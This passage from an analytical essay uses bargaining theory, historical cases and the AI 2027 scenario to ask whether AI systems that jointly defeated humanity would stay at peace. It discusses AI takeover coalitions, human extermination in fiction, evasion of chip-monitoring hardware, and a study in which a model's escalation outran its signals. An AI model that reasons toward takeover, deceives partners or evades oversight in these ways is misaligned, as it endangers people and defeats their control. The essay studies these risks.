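Lock-in increases the surplus, so it takes a larger shift in power to cause a war. The next table applies Powell's condition to the invented model, except that A and B are now evenly matched and A's chance of winning is about to rise. The discount rate is 1%.

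| What war costs the winner | Rise in A's chance of winning within a year that makes B attack |
|---|---|
| Joint benefit for 5 years | 1.3 percentage points |
| Joint benefit for 20 years | 3.6 percentage points |
| Joint benefit for 5 years, and a tenth of everything permanently | 12.6 percentage points |

Shifts of a few percentage points could easily happen. In the earlier example of two systems with equal numbers of chips, the one with a factory added 20% in a year and the other lost 10%. If a system's chance of winning equalled its share of the chips, the first system's chance would rise from 50% to 57%. That seven-point rise is enough to cause a war in the first two cases but not in the third.

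The rising side could try to prevent the shift. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength. He compares this to the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A system with the only chip factory could help its partner build another. A second factory would reassure the partner more than a promise of yearly chip deliveries, which the owner could stop once it was stronger.

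Concessions can also make A more dangerous to B. If B hands over data centres to keep the peace, A becomes better able to attack and can demand more next year. Finland faced a similar risk in 1939, when Stalin demanded islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they did not trust him to stop there. The refusal led to a destructive war.

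Powell explains that concessions of this kind need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly, because the declining side can give way little by little. The danger comes from a concession that changes the odds suddenly. If fighting destroys a tenth of everything and both sides are very patient, a concession has to shift the odds by at least 11 percentage points to create this danger. Giving up a strategic mountain pass might cause such a shift between two armies, and giving up the only factory that makes the machines for printing advanced chips might cause one between two AI systems.

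### The advantage of attacking first

Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead player cannot punish the killer. This is a serious problem for the hope that concern for their reputations would make AI systems keep their promises. If only two were left, and one destroyed the other, no one would remain to distrust the winner for breaking its promise.

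Suppose that whichever system strikes first has a 55% chance of winning, perhaps because it can disable some of its partner's machines over the network. At a discount rate of 1% and a rebuild time of five years, each system would again need at least 65.5 a year to refrain from attacking, so no division of 120 could satisfy both. If war also destroyed a tenth of everything, each would need only 58.9, and an equal division of 60 each would keep the peace.

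Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer acceptable deals. AI systems that had just defeated humans would have no record of peace to reassure them. Cyberattacks might also give the first to strike a larger advantage than railways and artillery did.

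### The expense of staying on guard

Powell describes another cause of war that does not require a shift in power. If two sides must arm themselves to keep the peace, they pay for it every year, and one may prefer a single war that could end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States did not attack, which suggests that the expense was bearable or that war looked worse.

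Suppose in the model that A and B are equally likely to win a war, and that each spends g a year guarding against the other, which the winner can stop spending. Peace is then worth 60 − g to each. At a discount rate of 1% and a rebuild time of five years, war is worth half of 119, or 59.5. Attacking is therefore better than peace once guarding costs each system more than about 0.5 a year, which is less than 1% of its income.

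If war destroyed a tenth of everything, the systems could each spend up to 6.4 a year before either preferred to fight. The calculation may exaggerate the attraction of war, because a victorious system might still need guards against its own subordinate agents or surviving humans. But it suggests that if lock-in were their only other reason for peace, two patient systems would need a way to watch each other that used few resources.

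### What writers on AI expect

Most published work on conflict between AI systems is about advanced systems in general, not former partners that have just defeated humanity. It often refers to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out the conditions under which research could make such conflicts less likely. In one post of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon to argue that great intelligence would not be enough to prevent wars that leave every side worse off.

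Clifton takes seriously the hope that AGIs would be better than states at showing what they know and binding themselves to agreements, for example by building a joint successor to carry out a treaty, but he gives three reasons they might still fail. Making themselves easier to inspect might take so long that a rival gained a decisive advantage. They might be able to start a war before they could bind themselves. And very complex systems might be unable to prove they had revealed everything relevant.

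Better commitments could even cause some conflicts. Two systems might each commit to accepting no less than 60% of the resources without knowing that the other had done the same. Both would then be bound to fight, and firmer commitments would make it harder to back down. Clifton suggests they could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on a procedure to follow when their commitments conflict.

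*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise treats bargaining as a skill distinct from intelligence, noting that humans are intelligent and have still fought catastrophic wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AI systems might solve cooperation problems that people cannot, but could also create more complicated ones. It compares them with adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. *The Polarity Problem* warns that a world with several superintelligent systems could fall into "long-term ineffectual warfare" even if many of them were aligned with human values.

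Other writers give reasons to expect cooperation. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether systems with different goals might agree in advance to share the proceeds of a takeover. In an example it takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI that wants to make staples writes a commitment to share into its own code, where an AI that wants to make paperclips can check it. If such checks worked, the two would have much less to fear from each other after victory. But the commitment would have to survive any later changes to the code, and the paperclip-maker would have to know that it was examining the system that would hold power.

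*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into relationships other than conquest or extermination. The paper is about how AGI would treat humans, but its argument might apply better to two AI systems because they are more likely to be close in strength. According to Mohseni, however, partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

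Experiments with current AI models offer some evidence about how those models behave, but none about superintelligent ones. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which each agent chose every round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Chupilkin told the agents how the outcomes ranked, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, both sides attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. In the basic version, agents did not know how many rounds the game would last.

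Of 80 two-agent games, 65% ended in war, almost always in the first round. When the agents could send each other non-binding public messages, only 42.5% ended in war. The instructions made a successful surprise attack better than peace, contrary to the last premise of the lock-in argument. The results therefore show how the models behave when shared assets are not enough to deter an attack, but not how often that would happen.

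Messages are less reassuring if the sender does not act on them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models manage simulated nuclear crises and compared their signals with their actions. In 21 games, Anthropic's Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it escalated further than it had signalled 70% of the time. A partner that trusted Claude because of its behaviour at low levels would have been badly prepared for a serious crisis.

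### More than two members

The invented model has only two systems, and a third could make an attack more or less attractive. Suppose that A, B and C each draw 60 a year from a total of 180, and that a winner can immediately replace any joint benefit. If A has a 55% chance of defeating B but must then fight C with an even chance of winning, it has a 27.5% chance of ending up with everything. Attacking would therefore bring A an average of 49.5 a year, less than the 60 it draws in peace.

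But A and C might attack B together. If they had an 80% chance of winning and then shared the total equally, each could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 a year. They would then face the two-member problem, and each would know that the other had just betrayed a partner. Either might refuse to join the attack for fear of being attacked next, so the third system could protect B even without caring about B.

In Chupilkin's experiment, war ended 65% of two-agent games and 81.3% of three-agent games. The increase may be largely because a third agent is one more player who might attack. If agents chose independently and attacked at the same rate as in the two-agent games, war would end about 79% of three-agent games.

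### Attitudes to risk

The model also assumes A is risk-neutral, meaning it values an even chance of 120 as much as a certain 60. Fearon thinks state leaders are usually more cautious, since they want to keep their territory and power. An AI system might be much more or much less cautious.

Suppose A could replace the joint benefit at once. If its satisfaction rose only with the square root of its income, it would need a 71% chance of winning before it attacked, but a 25% chance would be enough if its satisfaction rose with the square of its income. This gap is far larger than the ten percentage points lock-in could add for a risk-neutral system. A would be very cautious if it could fully achieve its goal with its present share, while a goal that required nearly all the world's resources would make even a poor chance of victory attractive.

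Powell points out that two risk-seeking parties could still do better than fighting by drawing lots for everything, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction. However, the loser of the draw would still have its machines and could fight anyway.

Clifton thinks AI systems are unlikely to be purely spiteful, wanting to harm each other for its own sake. But training that rewards an AI for doing better than its opponents could make it somewhat spiteful. Such a system would count part of its partner's losses as a gain, so the joint benefit would restrain it less.

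### Wars that don't end in total victory

An attack on a system with copies in many places might easily end in stalemate. Suppose 30% of attacks do, leaving each side with 45 a year, and A still wins 55% of the rest. At a discount rate of 1% and a rebuild time of five years, the attack is worth about 59.3 a year, slightly less than peace. If neither system could completely destroy the other, that might give them more reason to stay at peace than a shared factory would.

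A might also take something small without starting a full war. Suppose it seizes data centres that yield B 5 a year. B still has 55 a year if it continues the partnership, but only 45 if it ends the joint operation in protest, and a full war would be worth 53.6. Unless B can punish A with less loss to itself, or expects further seizures, its best response is to do nothing. The joint assets then help A, because B would lose too much by giving them up.

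## Ties built on purpose to make a breakup costly

Shared power stations and chip factories would discourage a breakup only as a side effect of their ordinary use. Members who expected to quarrel after victory could also build ties specifically to deter attacks on each other. European governments tried this after the Second World War, and researchers have proposed devices that could do something similar with AI chips.

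### The European Coal and Steel Community

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. Both countries would have needed coal and steel to fight a major war. According to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, the aim was to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in founding the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

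The governments pooled the authority to regulate their coal and steel industries and removed tariffs and quotas on trade in both products among themselves. But the mines and steelworks kept their owners and stayed within reach of national police and armies. The High Authority could tax firms, lend to them, fine them for breaking its rules, and block cartels and mergers. It could also ask firms about their investment plans, which would have made it harder for a government to build up an arms industry in secret. It needed the governments' consent for stronger measures. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked them for emergency powers to limit production, and they refused.

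A government that wanted war could have told its steelworks to ignore the High Authority, which had no police and relied on national authorities to collect its fines. So war was still materially possible, though preparing for it would have been more disruptive and easier to notice.

Historians disagree about how much the Community constrained France and Germany. Alan Milward argued that governments joined for national reasons. France wanted secure supplies of German coal for its steel industry, while West Germany wanted to end the one-sided controls the victors had placed on the Ruhr, its main industrial region. John Gillingham considered the Community a diplomatic success that never managed the coal and steel industries as its founders had intended. France and Germany have stayed at peace, but they also had American troops nearby, a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and a West German army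 under NATO command. It is hard to say how much the Community contributed to that peace.

A tie based on one material also weakens when that material becomes less important. By the 1960s oil was replacing coal, and France had nuclear weapons. AI systems that tied themselves together by relying on today's chips would have the same problem if one of them found a very different way to compute.

### Hostages

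Williamson used the word "hostage" for something that a party puts up and would lose by breaking an agreement. Medieval rulers, for example, sent their sons to live at each other's courts, and two firms might each build a factory that is useful only for supplying the other. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments.

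A party that has given its partner a hostage loses more if it betrays that partner, and the hostage may compensate the victim. Offering a hostage can also reassure a partner, because a party that planned to cheat would be reluctant to offer one. Compensation would be of little use to an AI system destroyed by its partner, so the hostage would have to prevent the attack.

We can use the earlier model to estimate how large the hostage would have to be. With a 55% chance of winning, a discount rate of 1% and a rebuild time of five years, attacking was worth 65.5 a year to A and peace was worth 60. If A gives B control over assets that yield A 10 a year, and B permanently destroys them if A attacks, victory is worth about 109 a year instead of 119. An attack is then worth 0.55 × 109 = 59.95, slightly less than peace. If A had a 70% chance of winning, the hostage would have to yield more than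 33 a year, over half of A's income.

B must be able to destroy the hostage before losing the war, because otherwise A would recover it by winning. The hostage should also be worth much more to A, the giver, than to B. A data centre would be a poor choice because B could use it and might be tempted to keep it. The only key to A's encrypted records would be better, because B could erase it instantly and would gain little by keeping it.

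Such a key would also let B demand payment for not erasing A's records, which is another form of hold-up. If A held a similar key to B's records, it could make the same threat in return. But then either system might mistake a network fault for the start of an attack and erase records that the other could never replace.

### Assets that neither side can run alone

Two parties can also arrange for an asset to work only when both agree, most simply by splitting a key. Suppose a data centre runs only when someone enters the code 7294. A device gives A a random number, 3815, then subtracts it from the code and gives B the remainder, 3479, so the two numbers add up to the code. (If the random number is larger than the code, the device adds 10,000 to the code before subtracting, and the parties drop the leading 1 from their sum.) A learns nothing about the code from its own number, because each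 of the 10,000 possible codes would match some number that B might hold. Real keys are much longer, so guessing would not work.

Anyone who sees the full code once can use it again, so the two numbers must meet inside a device that neither party can open. Alternatively, the chips could require a separate digital signature from each party before starting a job, so that nobody ever puts a complete key together.

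Researchers have designed a similar mechanism for controlling exported chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that would unlock a chip for a fixed amount of work. When the licence ran out, the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator obtained another. If every licence needed signatures from both A and B, each could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one attacked the other, it would have only the work left on its current licences, but a month's supply would be enough if it could win in a week.

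If joint control only made captured chips useless, it would not deter a patient attacker. In the earlier model, A would still attack if victory brought it nothing for five years and then everything. Stopping A's own chips during the war might work better, because it could reduce A's chance of winning. At a discount rate of 1%, a fall in that chance from 55% to 50% would make peace slightly more attractive than war.

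But A would also stop signing B's licences, so both would have to fight with whatever chips they had kept outside the agreement. Joint locks can therefore make a small hidden stock more dangerous. If A had secretly kept 5% of its chips and B none, that 5% might decide the war, though it would have made little difference without the locks.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

Another solution is to build an enforcer that keeps running when one side cheats. The best-known description is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025 to forecast how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that its timing is close to what they thought most likely, though earlier than their median forecasts, and that they hope the events don't happen.

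In one of the two endings of AI 2027, an American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 negotiate in July 2028. Safer-4 is loyal to its American overseers. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and willing to betray China for a share of the resources in space. They agree that Safer-4, as the stronger side, will get most of those resources. Because neither trusts the other to keep the deal, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips. America knows the whole bargain, while China believes the treaty is only a peace agreement between the two countries.

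They do not need to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, either country would have to defeat its own machines before it could attack the other.

A simple calculation, which is not in the scenario, shows why the two sides replace their chips at the same pace. Suppose each side has 100 chips, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of all the chips used in it. When both have replaced 30, an attacker has its 70 old chips on its side, with its own 30 new ones and the other side's 100 against it, so its chance is 70/200 = 35%. When both have replaced half, it is 25%. But if A has replaced 50 and B only 10, B's chance when attacking is 45% and A's is still 25%. The side that moves faster gives up more of its ability to attack. In the scenario, the two sides plan to finish at about the same time, and can replace their most important chips first so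 that either would soon lose a lot by cheating.

In the other ending, both AIs are misaligned, which is closer to the case of an AI coalition. They also create Consensus-1, which serves the interests of both, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes. They make this bargain before they get rid of humans. A coalition that waited until after victory would have to replace its members with a shared successor while each member was already free to attack the others.

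AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a similar bargain among three AIs, two of them misaligned. The misaligned AIs first merge their operations, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout a Chinese AI company. Each would like to cooperate only until it can seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they remain interdependent. That interdependence would not be enough to secure their later deal with the third AI, which is loyal to the United States and might soon become strong enough to defeat them both.

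The three design Consensus-1, but making enough of its special chips takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The author acknowledges that the treaty could just as well have collapsed. Even the AIs are not completely confident that they have given Consensus-1 the goals they wanted.

The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that served the interests of many nations. He had problems with both, but admits that this may be due to a lack of imagination. Since he took the idea from *AI 2027*, the second scenario is not independent evidence for it. A story can make a plan easier to examine, but the plan's success in the story is not evidence that it would work.

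The hardest part of this plan may be giving Consensus-1 the right goals, since misaligned AIs might be no better at this than their developers were. If they failed, they would have handed most of the world's chips to a system none of them could overrule.

### What hardware can do now

Much of the equipment for such a treaty does not yet exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters can already reveal large computing projects. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely enough. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own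 operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, though this would take considerable political will and some help from the countries under inspection. The two assessments are compatible, because crude methods are available now and precise ones are not. An inspector can see that a data centre has no power, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a working data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computing from forbidden computing.

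To make that distinction, some researchers would add a monitor to every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof case containing the AI chip and a second processor, which could report what the chip was doing or block it from breaking agreed rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's cables for later checking, though so far this is only an outline of a design.

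These proposals are for agreements between governments or companies. Two advanced AI systems might develop the devices much faster than Ansari expects, but they would still need factories to make them and time to install them. The devices would also be harder to inspect, since each system might be better than any human engineer at hiding a flaw.

### Trusting a device that a rival helped to build

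If A builds the locks, B has to worry about a hidden flaw that would let A switch off B's chips while keeping its own running. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine this problem for rival groups of countries. The groups could design the locks together and make each other justify every choice, so that a deliberate weakness would be harder to slip in.

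If the rivals didn't trust each other enough for that, each could make its own version of the monitoring processor. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor could then be exploited only if the other had the same flaw. The rivals would still need a case that neither could open, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's case inside the other's. They think the duplication might raise security spending from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which could be acceptable.

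A sound design is not enough if someone alters the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors in the factories and thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If A had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tested sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 tampered devices the chance would be under 10%, and with one it would be 0.1%. Random testing is a reasonable safeguard against a plan that needs thousands of chips, such as secretly training a powerful model, but a poor one against smuggling a model out, which might take only one compromised device.

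Ansari argues that because no device can resist every attack, a realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence, as international nuclear inspections do. Such evidence may be enough for governments, which could respond to a violation with sanctions or a military build-up. It would reassure an AI system much less if a violation could lead to the system's destruction before the next inspection.

### Secret substitutes and vetoes

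A member could also leave the devices alone and build chips without them in a hidden factory, or use a stock of chips that it had never declared. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect, but smaller ones might escape notice. Better algorithms could let a member do more with fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use ordinary computer chips or gaming chips to break an agreement. An enforcer that ran on most of the world's chips could tolerate a fairly large hidden stock, whereas joint locks could tolerate very little.

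Joint control also gives each member a veto, which it could use to demand concessions or block changes the others need. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had decided, and neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so. Surviving humans might similarly try to deceive one member of an AI coalition into withholding its signature. With only two signatories, a technical fault on either side could also stop every chip.

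A coalition of three could let any two members approve a decision, but then two could switch off the third's chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss supermajorities and a basic set of rules that would stay in force when the parties couldn't agree. Any such fallback weakens the tie, because it also reduces what members would lose in a breakup. If every chip could always run at 80% of its speed without permission, each member would lose only a fifth of its computing power whether the coalition deadlocked or broke up.

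### Relying on the same law

AI systems might also tie themselves together through law. In a 2009 blog post excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than whether they share human values. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the local people to respect their property. He thought humans could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans.

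The argument depends on the AI systems having something to lose. Two AI systems that relied on human courts and property records to trade with each other would have reason to hesitate before robbing humans, because each might then doubt that the law would protect it from the other. This could keep a coalition against humans from forming. If one formed anyway and won, its members might keep using the law in their dealings with each other.

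The AIs could rewrite the law to exclude humans, keeping every rule about contracts, theft and inheritance and changing only who is allowed to own things. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced debts and contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property, and the slaveholders' own property rights did not collapse as a result. In the ending of *AI 2027* with two misaligned AIs, Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans and goes on serving both its makers.

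Excluding humans might still make the weaker AI systems nervous. If A, B and C had agreed to take everything from humans, B might wonder whether A and C would next take everything from B. Hanson's argument is more persuasive if there are many AI systems of similar strength and no obvious line between those the law protects and those it doesn't, because each could then fear losing its rights next. But the line between humans and machines is easy to draw. Also, if only two systems were left, there would be no third party to enforce the law against the one that broke it.
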